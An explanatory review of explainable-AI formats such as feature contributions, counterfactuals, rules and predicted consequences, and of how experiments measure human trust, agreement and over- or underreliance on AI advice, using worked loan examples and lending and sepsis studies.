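# How the Type of Explanation Affects Trust in and Agreement with AI Advice

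## The main types of explanation and what they tell the user

An AI system that supports decisions usually gives short advice, such as to approve a loan, order a scan or reject a claim. Many systems also explain why they gave the advice or what is likely to result from following it. Researchers call the field that develops these explanations explainable AI, or XAI. It grew up around machine-learning models whose calculations are too complicated for a person to follow, and its designers hoped that explanations would help people decide when to rely on these models. An explanation may describe the case being decided, other cases or future outcomes. Many experiments now test whether these differences affect how much people trust an AI, how often they follow its advice and whether they notice when it is wrong.

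Many of those experiments use loan applications because most people can judge one without training. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 participants received applicant profiles with eleven details each. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on eight loan requests, with explanations in one of four formats or none. The loan example below is invented and simple enough to work through by hand.

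### One loan, seven explanations

An applicant with a monthly income of $5,000 and a credit score of 600 asks to borrow $3,000. A model calculates the chance of repayment from these three inputs, and the system advises lending when that chance is 0.50 or more. This applicant's chance is 0.40, so the advice is "do not lend". The lender might see any of the following explanations beside that advice.

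| Format | What the lender sees | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | Income +0.10, credit score -0.25, loan amount -0.05 | Which of this applicant's details pushed the output up or down? |
| Global feature importance | Credit score 55%, income 30%, loan amount 15% | Which details matter most to the model in general? |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier borrowers with similar details: two defaulted, one repaid | How did comparable loans turn out? |
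| Counterfactual | With a credit score of 640, the advice would have been "lend" | What change to the application would flip the advice? |
| Rule | Credit score at most 620, income at most $5,000, loan at least $2,700: do not lend | Which conditions are enough to produce this advice? |
| Predicted consequences | Lend: -$180. Decline: $0 | What result does the model expect from each choice? |
| Written explanation | "The credit score is well below average, and a good income does not make up for it." | Depends on what the text covers |

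### Contributions and importance

Feature contributions split one output among the inputs that went into it. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced as one member of a wider family with the same additive form:

output = average output + sum of the contributions

If the model's average output over all applicants is 0.60, the calculation for this applicant runs:

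0.60 + 0.10 - 0.25 - 0.05 = 0.40

When the model is a simple weighted sum and its inputs are independent of one another, each contribution is the input's weight times the difference between its value and the average. Suppose each point of credit score adds 0.0025 to the output and the average score is 700. For an applicant with a score of 600, the contribution is 0.0025 × (600 - 700), or -0.25. More complicated models need another step, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. SHAP starts from the average output, reveals the applicant's details one at a time and records how the expected output changes. The order affects the result, so SHAP averages over every possible order, of which there are six for three inputs.

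A contribution therefore has meaning only against a point of comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that every one of them needs such a reference, stated or not. Changing the reference can change a contribution's sign. Suppose the designers compare this applicant with the typical approved applicant, who earns $6,000 a month and gets an output of 0.87. The contributions become -0.10 for income, -0.30 for credit score and -0.07 for loan amount. Added to 0.87, they still give 0.40. Both displays are correct, even though income counts in the applicant's favour in the first and against the applicant in the second.

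Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). A contribution also does not measure cause and effect in the world, so the -0.25 does not show whether a higher credit score would make this person more likely to repay. Users may still read it that way. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) worked through prototypes with 32 laypeople for *EUCA*, a design framework for explanations, which lists an "illusion of causality" among the weaknesses of this format.

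Global feature importance looks similar on a screen but contains much less information about the applicant. For example, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) computed it for a tree-based model by adding up how much each input reduced the model's error and scaling the totals to 100%. The display is the same for every applicant, so a lender who sees "credit score 55%" cannot tell whether this applicant's score helped or hurt. Researchers often call both formats "feature-based explanations", so readers cannot tell from that label which one an experiment's participants saw.

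### Similar cases, counterfactuals and rules

Similar past cases, the most common kind of example-based explanation, prompt the lender to reason by analogy. Their value depends on how the system picks them. Jin and colleagues define a similar example by its features alone, so its outcome may match the current advice or contradict it. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) describes example-based explanations as comparable cases whose outcomes resemble the model's prediction. Under that second definition, the invented display would leave out the borrower who repaid and show the lender only defaults.

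A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the format for people subject to automated decisions, who may want to understand a refusal, contest it or do better next time. In their example, an applicant was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but usually several different changes would work. In the invented case, an income of $6,000 or a loan of $2,000 would also change the advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several varied counterfactuals may be more useful than the single closest one, since some things are easier to change than others. They also stress that a counterfactual describes the decision system and need not match reality,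 so an applicant who reaches 640 gets a different output but may not be a better risk.

A rule is a broader claim than a counterfactual. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that a rule must hold for every case that meets its conditions, while a counterfactual requires only that at least one changed case has the other result. One approved applicant with a score of 610, an income of $4,000 and a loan of $3,000 would refute the rule in the table.

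Finding a rule is harder when the model is opaque. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, generate artificial applicants similar to the real one and run the model on each. They then fit a small decision tree to the model's decisions and take the rule from the branch where the real applicant falls. In their example, the rule for an unemployed 22-year-old asking for 10,000 is "age at most 25, no job, amount above 5,000: deny". They also list changes that would lead to approval, such as having a clerk's job and a car. The rule describes the small tree, so it is only as good as the tree's approximation of the model for similar applicants.

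### Predicted consequences

Predicted consequences concern what comes after the decision, whereas the formats so far all concern the model's inputs or its past data. Jakubik and colleagues tested predicted consequences in a lending experiment. They describe systems that estimate a result for every available option, in a unit such as dollars, and recommend the option with the best estimate. For example, an applicant might have a 40% chance of repaying a loan. If a repaid loan earns the lender $900 on average and a default costs $900, lending to this applicant has an expected result of 0.40 × $900 - 0.60 × $900, or -$180. Declining brings $0, so the system advises the lender to decline.

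The same idea suits systems that act on their own. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a software agent justify its route by simulating where that route and the user's preferred route would each lead.

Feature contributions describe the information that went into the model, whereas predicted consequences describe an expected future and can leave out the applicant's details altogether. Predicted consequences also differ from counterfactual explanations because they change the decision rather than the case. For example, "With a credit score of 640, lend" describes a slightly different applicant, while "Lend: -$180" describes the actual applicant and a different choice by the lender.

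The term "counterfactual" can be confusing here because it has a second use. *Optimal Policy Trees* (2020), a paper on learning such recommendations from past records, uses "counterfactual outcomes" to mean the results of options that nobody took. These results are the hard part of the method because the records don't contain them. A lender's files show how approved loans turned out, but they don't show how refused loans would have turned out. A model can estimate the missing results only under assumptions. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026), a more recent method of the same family, assumes unconfoundedness, which means roughly that the records include everything that influenced both the past decision and its result. If loan officers refused people based on impressions they never recorded, the assumption fails and the -$180 may be wrong.

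The lender cannot see any of this from the display. The display also can never conflict with the advice, because the advice is the option with the best figure. It does give the lender a sense of the margin, since -$180 is a closer call than -$2,000 would be.

### Written explanations

A written explanation can present the same content as any other format, such as feature contributions, an earlier borrower's case or a warning of a loss. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates free-text reasons from highlights and chain-of-thought. Highlights mark the words in a text that mattered most to the output, so they are another form of feature contributions. Chain-of-thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer.

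Sun also distinguishes three qualities that are often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, useful if it helps them reach their goal, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. Prose can easily be plausible without being faithful. A language model could write the sentence in the table from the application form alone, without access to the scoring model's calculations, and the lender couldn't tell. The other formats can be unfaithful too, but a technician could check their numbers and conditions against the model.

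### Trust, agreement and reliance

Trust is the user's attitude toward the AI, which researchers measure by questionnaire. Agreement is the share of cases in which the user's final decision matches the AI's advice. Reliance is acting on the advice, whether right or wrong. Overreliance is following incorrect advice, as when the lender turns away an applicant who would have repaid. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Calibration is how closely trust or reliance tracks the AI's actual chance of being right.

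A person's attitude towards an AI system may not match their behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that one person may trust a system highly because it shares their views, without assessing its advice, while another may distrust a system but have to rely on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the concern about both kinds of mismatch to 1990s research on automation, which treated misuse (relying too much) and disuse (relying too little) as opposite failures.

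The idea of calibration comes from the same tradition, which aimed to help operators of industrial systems decide when to depend on their tools. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust counts as calibrated in that literature when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, a lender's trust in the AI is not well calibrated if it comes from the professional look of the charts, even if the AI is trustworthy.

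### Two rival expectations

Suppose the credit score of 600 is a clerical error and the true figure is 700, so the advice is wrong. A lender who sees "credit score -0.25" and remembers a better credit report has a reason to overrule it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) recounts that explanations were expected to help in this way, by showing people how the machine reached its advice so that they could spot faulty reasoning. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the narrower claim that an explanation helps to the extent that it makes the advice easier to check. On either account the format should matter, because the lender cannot tell from "lend: -$180" that the credit score is what to check.

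The rival expectation is that most users won't check every explanation, because checking takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. Simply having an explanation can influence that impression, whatever the explanation contains. Consistent with this, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

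The two expectations differ on wrong advice. If explanations help users catch errors, agreement should fall when the AI is wrong and hold steady or rise when it is right. If explanations make any advice look competent, agreement should rise in both cases. Overall accuracy is a poor way to tell these effects apart, because a general rise in agreement also improves decisions whenever the AI is right more often than the user. For example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in its two comparisons, but their effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

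## Measuring trust, agreement and calibration

A trust questionnaire usually lists a few statements that users rate from 1 to 7, and the score is the average of their ratings. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy".

Using several statements lets researchers check the questionnaire. If people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others, the statements probably measure the same attitude. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) point out in *Perceived System Predictability* that a single question does not allow this check, and that studies of explanations typically use improvised, unvalidated questions.

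An average trust rating of 4.5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular accuracy, so researchers cannot tell from one score whether users trust a system too much. To measure calibration, they can give people systems of different accuracy and check whether trust ratings rise with accuracy. They can also compare how often users follow right and wrong advice, which does not require a questionnaire.

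### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Suppose a lender in a two-step study judges twelve loan applications with an AI that is right on eight of them. The lender first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and may change the decision.

| The AI's advice | The lender's first answer | Loans | After seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5 | Keeps all 5 answers |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | Switches on 2 |
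| Wrong | Right | 2 | Switches on 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Keeps both answers |

The lender's final decision matches the advice on ten of the twelve loans, so the agreement rate is 83%. On seven of those ten, the lender and the AI agreed from the start, and on the other three the lender switched. The switch rate, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines it, covers only the loans on which the first answer differed from the advice. The lender switched on three of these five loans, or 60%. When users see the advice straight away, they give no first answer, so researchers can calculate the agreement rate but not the switch rate.

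Some tasks ask for a number instead of a choice, and there researchers can use the weight of advice. This is the user's movement toward the advice divided by the distance between the advice and the first answer. If the lender first puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 70%, the AI puts it at 40% and the lender settles on 55%, the calculation is:

weight of advice = (70 - 55) / (70 - 40) = 0.5

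Weight of advice is the change in a user's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and the user's initial estimate. A user who ignores the advice scores 0, one who moves halfway toward it scores 0.5, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in the appendix to their review. Their version would give 2 for the user who moves halfway and would be undefined for the user who ignores the advice.

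In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) measured trust by how far participants moved their answers, which would be 15 points for the lender. Participants predicted school pupils' grades, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Movement alone can mislead, because a user who starts 5 points from the advice can move only 5 points toward it, even by adopting it completely.

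### Separating right advice from wrong

None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that do:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which the user switches to the advice. The lender did so on two loans out of three, or 67%.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the user keeps the first answer. The lender did so on one loan out of two, or 50%.

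A user who always told right advice from wrong would score 100% on both rates. The rates leave out the seven loans on which the lender and the AI agreed from the start. The lender followed right advice on seven of eight loans, but this is weak evidence of good judgement, because on five of those seven the advice only confirmed what the lender already thought. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise notes that nobody can infer reliance when the user's first answer matches the advice.

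The rates also help to show whether the lender adds anything to the AI. The lender avoided one of the AI's mistakes by keeping a right answer against wrong advice, but made one mistake the AI had not made by keeping a wrong answer against right advice. The lender therefore made eight right decisions, the same number the AI would have made alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results that beat both the user alone and the AI alone, which is stricter than the usual meaning.

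Researchers calculate overreliance in several ways, and the results can differ widely. The AI was wrong on four loans, and the lender's final decision matched its advice on three of them, or 75%. *Adjust for Trust* counts only the loans where the lender's first answer differed from the wrong advice. There were two such loans, and the lender switched to the AI's advice on one, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides that one loan by all five loans where the lender first disagreed with the AI, which gives 20%. Overreliance figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same denominator.

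### What accuracy can and cannot show

Many studies also report accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. When a task has only two options, rejecting wrong advice always means choosing the right option. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, then:

accuracy = *a* × (share of right advice followed) + (1 - *a*) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

For the lender this is 8/12 × 7/8 + 4/12 × 1/4, which comes to 8/12, or 67%.

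The agreement rate alone does not settle the accuracy, but it does limit it. Let *r* be the agreement rate, and let *x* be the share of all cases in which the user follows right advice. The user then follows wrong advice in a share *r* - *x* of cases, and rejects wrong advice in the remaining (1 - *a*) - (*r* - *x*). Adding the two kinds of right decision gives:

accuracy = *x* + (1 - *a*) - (*r* - *x*) = 2*x* + 1 - *a* - *r*

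For given values of *a* and *r*, only *x* can vary. It cannot exceed *a*, the amount of right advice, or *r*, the amount of advice followed. It also cannot fall below 0, or below *a* + *r* - 1 when that is larger, because a user who follows more advice than there is wrong advice must follow some right advice too. Putting these limits into the formula gives the range:

lowest accuracy = |*a* + *r* - 1|

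highest accuracy = 1 - |*a* - *r*|

If an AI is right 66.7% of the time, a user who follows 66.7% of its advice could have an accuracy anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. At 90% agreement, the range shrinks to between 56.7% and 76.7%, because the user rejects only 10% of the advice. The user's accuracy is 10 points above the AI's if all the rejected advice was wrong, and 10 points below it if all of it was right. Jakubik and colleagues printed 43.3% to 77.7% for this case, which does not fit their own definition of reliance as the proportion of advice that people follow. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, a later paper from an overlapping team (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023), has bounds equivalent to those derived here.

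Users can agree with AI advice more often without making more accurate decisions. Suppose an AI gives advice on twelve loans, and eight pieces of advice are right and four are wrong. One user follows six of the right pieces and two of the wrong ones, an agreement rate of 67%. Another follows all twelve, a rate of 100%. Both make eight right decisions, because the second user's two extra right decisions from following more right advice are offset by two extra mistakes from following more wrong advice.

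Schoeffer and colleagues give a more extreme hypothetical case, with an AI that is right 70% of the time. Two kinds of explanation each raise users' accuracy from 50% to 60%. One lowers agreement with the AI from 50% to 30%, and users reject all of the wrong advice. The other raises agreement to 90%, and users follow all of the wrong advice. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

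A score that combines right and wrong advice can improve even when people don't catch more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, appropriate reliance rose with explanations, but participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Readers can sometimes work out how often participants followed right and wrong advice from the AI's accuracy, the agreement rate and the final accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues. In one group, the AI was right about 67% of the time, and participants agreed with 85.9% of its advice and made the right decision 61.5% of the time. Those figures imply that they followed about 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice, so they showed no ability to tell right advice from wrong.

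The AI's accuracy within the experiment also affects what a study can find. If the AI is right with probability *a* and users follow its advice with probability *r*, whether it is right or wrong, their expected accuracy is *a* × *r* + (1 - *a*) × (1 - *r*). With an AI that is right 66.7% of the time, raising their agreement from 66.7% to 90% lifts their accuracy from 55.6% to 63.3%, even though they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. The gain disappears if the AI is right exactly half the time. Schemmer and colleagues arranged this by choosing cases on which their model, normally 86% accurate, was right half the time.

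If the AI in a study is always right, *a* is 1 and accuracy equals the agreement rate, so anything that raises agreement looks like an improvement. Such a study cannot detect whether an explanation causes overreliance, because there is no wrong advice to follow.

### How far ratings and behaviour diverge

Schemmer and colleagues analysed data from 199 participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half saw the AI's advice with feature contributions, shown as highlighted words. Trust, measured by questionnaire, was almost the same in both groups, at 4.40 with highlights and 4.45 without. But when their first judgement was wrong and the advice was right, participants with highlights switched to the advice in 38.9% of cases, compared with 29.6% for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05).

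Trust was still somewhat related to behaviour in that experiment. More trusting participants switched to correct advice more often, but they also kept their own correct answers less often when the advice was wrong. Their trust was associated with following advice in general, which is different from being able to recognise good advice.

People may also follow advice from an assistant they do not trust much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Ratings mostly tracked reliance across these experiments, so not every comparison shows this gap. But when participants got no feedback, their ratings still partly reflected the assistant's quality, while their reliance did not reflect it at all. Researchers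 can therefore learn something from questionnaires that they would miss by measuring only behaviour.

Interviews suggest one reason for such gaps. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted the AI's competence, saying it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts' competence but relied on them little, which the paper attributes partly to social barriers to asking a person for help. Interviews like these can show that some people rely heavily on AI they don't trust, but not how common this is.

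People's sense of how well they understand a system can be misleading too. Schuff and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 people and a system that classified the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the system felt but not how well participants predicted its output. Making the system more random worsened their predictions but did not make it feel less predictable. Higher trust was also associated with worse predictions.

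Shafti and colleagues avoid questionnaires because people may give answers that seem desirable, and because people use rating scales differently. Instead, they treat movement toward the advice as a measure of trust. However, Schoeffer and colleagues note that time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect behaviour, and conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when such factors are present. If a lender follows the advice only to save time, this measure overstates their trust.

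### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies published since 2018 that used behaviour to measure appropriate reliance, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Of these 22 studies, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 underreliance. Only one used the weight of advice. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have not agreed on a common set of measures, and that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

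The studies also defined appropriate reliance differently. Ten compared only the user's final decision with the advice, so they counted any agreement with wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues in also considering the user's first answer. The remaining two assessed whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the user's decision.

Twenty of the studies used a two-step design, at least in part, in which participants answered before and after seeing the AI's advice. This lets researchers see when participants switch answers, but many people at work see an AI's advice before they have formed a view, and committing to an answer first may change how they treat the advice. Twenty studies relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Most studies measured reliance in single sessions, although people may rely on a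 system differently once they know it better.

Almost all of these measures assume that each case has one right answer. This assumption works for loan decisions in an experiment, where researchers know or can define the correct choice, but less well for language models, whose output may be partly right, or more useful to one person than to another. Raees and Papangelis suggest that such systems may need different measures, which researchers have barely begun to develop.

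## Predicted consequences compared with feature importance in a lending experiment

Only one experiment appears to have compared predicted consequences directly with feature importance. Jakubik and colleagues ran it in 2022 as a pilot for a larger study. They recruited 121 lay people online and asked each to decide on 12 applications for peer-to-peer loans, which private individuals make to one another through a website. The AI's advice was right on eight of the 12, so a participant who always followed it would have been 66.7% accurate.

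All participants saw the AI's recommendation, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw global feature importance, and a third saw predicted consequences in dollars of profit or loss.

### How a model estimates the result of each option

Past records do not show what would have happened under options that nobody took. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) treats this as the fundamental problem of models that recommend actions. The missing results also make such models hard to test, because developers cannot check estimates of them against held-back records, as they would with an ordinary prediction.

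The usual solution is to use results from similar cases. Jakubik and colleagues used a tree-based model, which groups applicants through a series of questions about their details. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a system that is easier to follow. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar earlier cases and sorts them by which of twelve treatment plans they received. It uses the share of patients who died under each plan as that plan's estimated risk, and recommends the plan with the lowest risk.

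The same method could produce the -$180 in the invented loan example if 40 of the 100 most similar borrowers had repaid and 60 had defaulted.

These estimates can be inaccurate when there is too little data. A hundred similar patients spread over twelve plans leaves about eight per plan. If ten patients received a plan whose true death rate is 20%, the estimated death rate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. Choosing the plan with the best estimate adds to the problem, because that estimate is likely to be too favourable.

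More data does not help if the people who received each option differed in ways the model does not account for. In an example from *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas*, a firm targets some customers to keep them from leaving, but a customer's engagement affects both whether the firm targets them and whether they leave.

### What the participants did

| | No explanation | Global feature importance | Predicted consequences |
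|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 62.0% | 62.5% | 70.9% |
| Right advice followed (calculated from accuracy) | about 80% | about 82% | about 84% |

Participants who saw predicted consequences followed wrong advice more often than the other groups, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Global feature importance made almost no difference.

Accuracy stayed within about a point of 66% in every group, so a study that reported only accuracy would have found nothing. The accuracy formula shows why. For the group without explanations, the calculation is:

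8/12 × 79.8% + 4/12 × 38.0% = 65.9%

For the group with predicted consequences, it is approximately:

8/12 × 84.4% + 4/12 × 29.1% = 66.0%

The second group followed wrong advice 8.9 percentage points more often, so its participants made an average of about 0.36 fewer right decisions on the four loans with wrong advice. Eight loans came with right advice, so an increase about half as large in following right advice was enough to offset that loss.

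The net effect on accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If people followed right and wrong advice at these rates, predicted consequences would lower their accuracy by about 2 percentage points with an AI that was right half the time, and raise it by about 3 points with an AI that was right 90% of the time. In both cases, users would be slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong. The share of right advice they followed exceeded the share of wrong advice they followed by about 18 points without explanations and about 14 points with predicted consequences.

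Jakubik and colleagues also looked separately at the loans for which the model forecast a loss. Participants who saw the forecast followed the advice on these loans 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 68.4% in the other two groups (p = 0.08).

### Loss aversion and other accounts

Jakubik and colleagues suggest that loss aversion could explain this pattern. The idea comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. In a simplified form:

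value of gaining *x* = *x*

value of losing *x* = -λ*x*, where λ is greater than 1

If λ is 2, which is close to many estimates, a forecast of -$180 weighs on the lender as much as a gain of $360 would. A lender inclined to approve the loan then needs a much stronger reason to overrule the AI. The advice "do not lend" implies the same loss without giving a figure.

A simpler account, which does not need loss aversion, is that forecasts raise agreement by making the advice look more precise. Apart from the size of the margin, the forecast only repeats the recommendation in the units of the decision, and it gives the lender nothing to check against the application. If this account is right, forecasts should raise agreement whether they show gains or losses.

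Forecasts may also direct attention to whatever they measure. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, studied risk scores like those judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, a decision that involves other goals besides reducing risk. In their online experiment with 2,140 lay people and two simulated government settings, risk scores made risk a more important factor in people's decisions. A dollar forecast could similarly make lenders think more about money, even if they weighed gains and losses equally.

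The pilot's results only partly fit loss aversion. Based on the figures above, the group with predicted consequences followed about 80% of all advice and 80.6% on loans with a forecast loss, so a forecast loss was hardly more persuasive than a forecast gain. The other groups followed about 74% to 75% of all advice but only 68% to 71% on the loans with a forecast loss. Participants without forecasts seem to have been somewhat reluctant to follow the AI on these loans, and the forecasts removed that reluctance. Loss aversion could explain this, but any clear reason to turn down an applicant who looked acceptable could have had the same effect.

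A direct test of loss aversion would keep the forecast the same and change the reference point. Some participants would see "lending loses $180" and others "declining saves $180". Loss aversion predicts that more people would follow the advice in the first group, whereas the simpler account predicts no difference. The test would ideally use real money, because the loan losses in the pilot were hypothetical and participants earned bonuses of 4 cents.

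Wording can also affect the advice a language model gives. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven language models the same odds worded neutrally, as gains and as losses. Switching from gains to losses changed the recommendation in 32% of 6,644 cases, mostly from "uncertain" to "no". Loss framing might therefore influence a lender who receives such advice twice, through the wording of the forecast and through its effect on the model's recommendation.

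### How much weight the pilot can bear

The study was too small to settle whether predicted consequences increase overreliance. An even split would put about 40 people in each group, and each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice. The 8.9-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about -1 to 19 points, even if one person's four decisions are treated as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A study would need about 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The result on forecast losses has a further weakness because it concerns only some of the loans.

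The comparison with feature importance is also limited because participants saw only global importance, which could not reveal a mistake about a particular applicant. The pilot therefore cannot show whether predicted consequences cause more overreliance than applicant-specific feature contributions do.

The two displays also differed in their risk of misleading people. When the AI wrongly advised against a loan, the dollar forecast shown to support that advice was also wrong, while the importance display contained nothing false about the applicant. This extra misinformation may explain some of the difference in results when the advice was wrong. A display of feature contributions based on an incorrect credit score might mislead people just as much.

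A less visible problem is that the right answers were themselves estimates. Suppose people follow 80% of right advice and 56% of wrong advice, but one in four of the loans that the researchers count as wrong advice really had right advice. The measured rate for wrong advice would then be:

0.75 × 56% + 0.25 × 80% = 62%

This kind of mistake would make people look worse at spotting errors than they are. Because it affects all three groups, it is more likely to hide differences between them than to create one.

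Jakubik and colleagues published the pilot in the proceedings of a 2022 machine-learning workshop, and nine papers in the Scopus database cite it. They announced a main study, but neither it nor an independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest follow-up is the paper by Schoeffer and colleagues on reliance and decision quality.

### Forecasts in treatment decisions

There is little other evidence on forecasts for each option, and it comes mostly from medicine. The missing experiment would randomly give some people a recommendation and others the same recommendation with forecasts, on cases where the right answer is known. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) came fairly close. Clinicians treating sepsis patients saw a text recommendation for one patient, then displays with more information, including predicted values for treatments, for later patients. But the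 displays always came in the same order, so any effect of the forecasts can't be separated from the effect of practice.

The sepsis trial by Sivaraman and colleagues is the largest of the medical studies, with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. To test which forecasts to show, the researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three displays, all built from the same mortality estimates. Each physician saw one case without the AI. The physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments in difficult cases. A panel of five specialists had rated every treatment beforehand without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the panel's top rating for that patient.

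| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| The treatment with the lowest estimated risk | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three treatments with low estimated risk | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three treatments with high estimated risk, to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation did better than those shown warnings (p = 0.002). Physicians' performance with each of the three displays did not differ significantly from their performance with no AI.

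Of everything in this trial, the warnings are most like a forecast of loss. Physicians rarely chose the flagged treatments even without the AI, so the warnings could change few decisions. But when the advice was poor and a warning covered a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing a flagged treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. False warnings of harm therefore deterred some physicians from a good option, much as false forecasts of loss may have deterred the lenders.

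The single recommendation also caused some overreliance. Physicians chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without the AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. They still did much better than the AI, apparently because many of them adjusted poor advice. For example, they might accept its plan for fluids but change its plan for vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. With poor advice, the share choosing a treatment next to the recommended one rose from 25.5% to 38.8% (p = 0.09), and these neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs confirmation. If it is right, the lending pilot is a limited guide to decisions with more options, because a lender who can only accept or decline has no neighbouring option.

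Physicians can also judge a forecast against their own knowledge, whereas a lay person looking at a forecast of -$180 has no comparable knowledge. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding on sepsis cases. In some versions of the system, the physician selected a treatment and saw the estimated risk for similar patients who had received it. One physician compared doing nothing with giving drugs that remove fluid, and chose the drugs because the forecast favoured them. Many others rejected a forecast that favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors, one of them citing a diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease.

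The physicians disagreed about whether the system was forecasting the right outcome. One thought survival was appropriate, while another was mainly thinking about getting patients off vasopressors. Lending avoids this problem because profit is an obvious measure of the outcome. The system also gave no answer when fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received the selected treatment. This spared users the least reliable estimates but frustrated those who wanted to evaluate unusual plans. There were only five or six decisions per case for each version of the system, so these sessions can show ways in which people use forecasts but not how common each one is.

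Users have more to decide when an AI forecasts two outcomes that conflict. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, studied clinicians who were adjusting radiation doses partway through treatment for lung or liver cancer. The clinicians first chose a dose on their own, then saw the AI's recommended dose and the estimated chances of controlling the tumour and of harming healthy tissue at every possible dose. A higher dose raises both chances, so the clinician has to weigh one against the other and can reasonably reject the recommendation while believing the forecasts.

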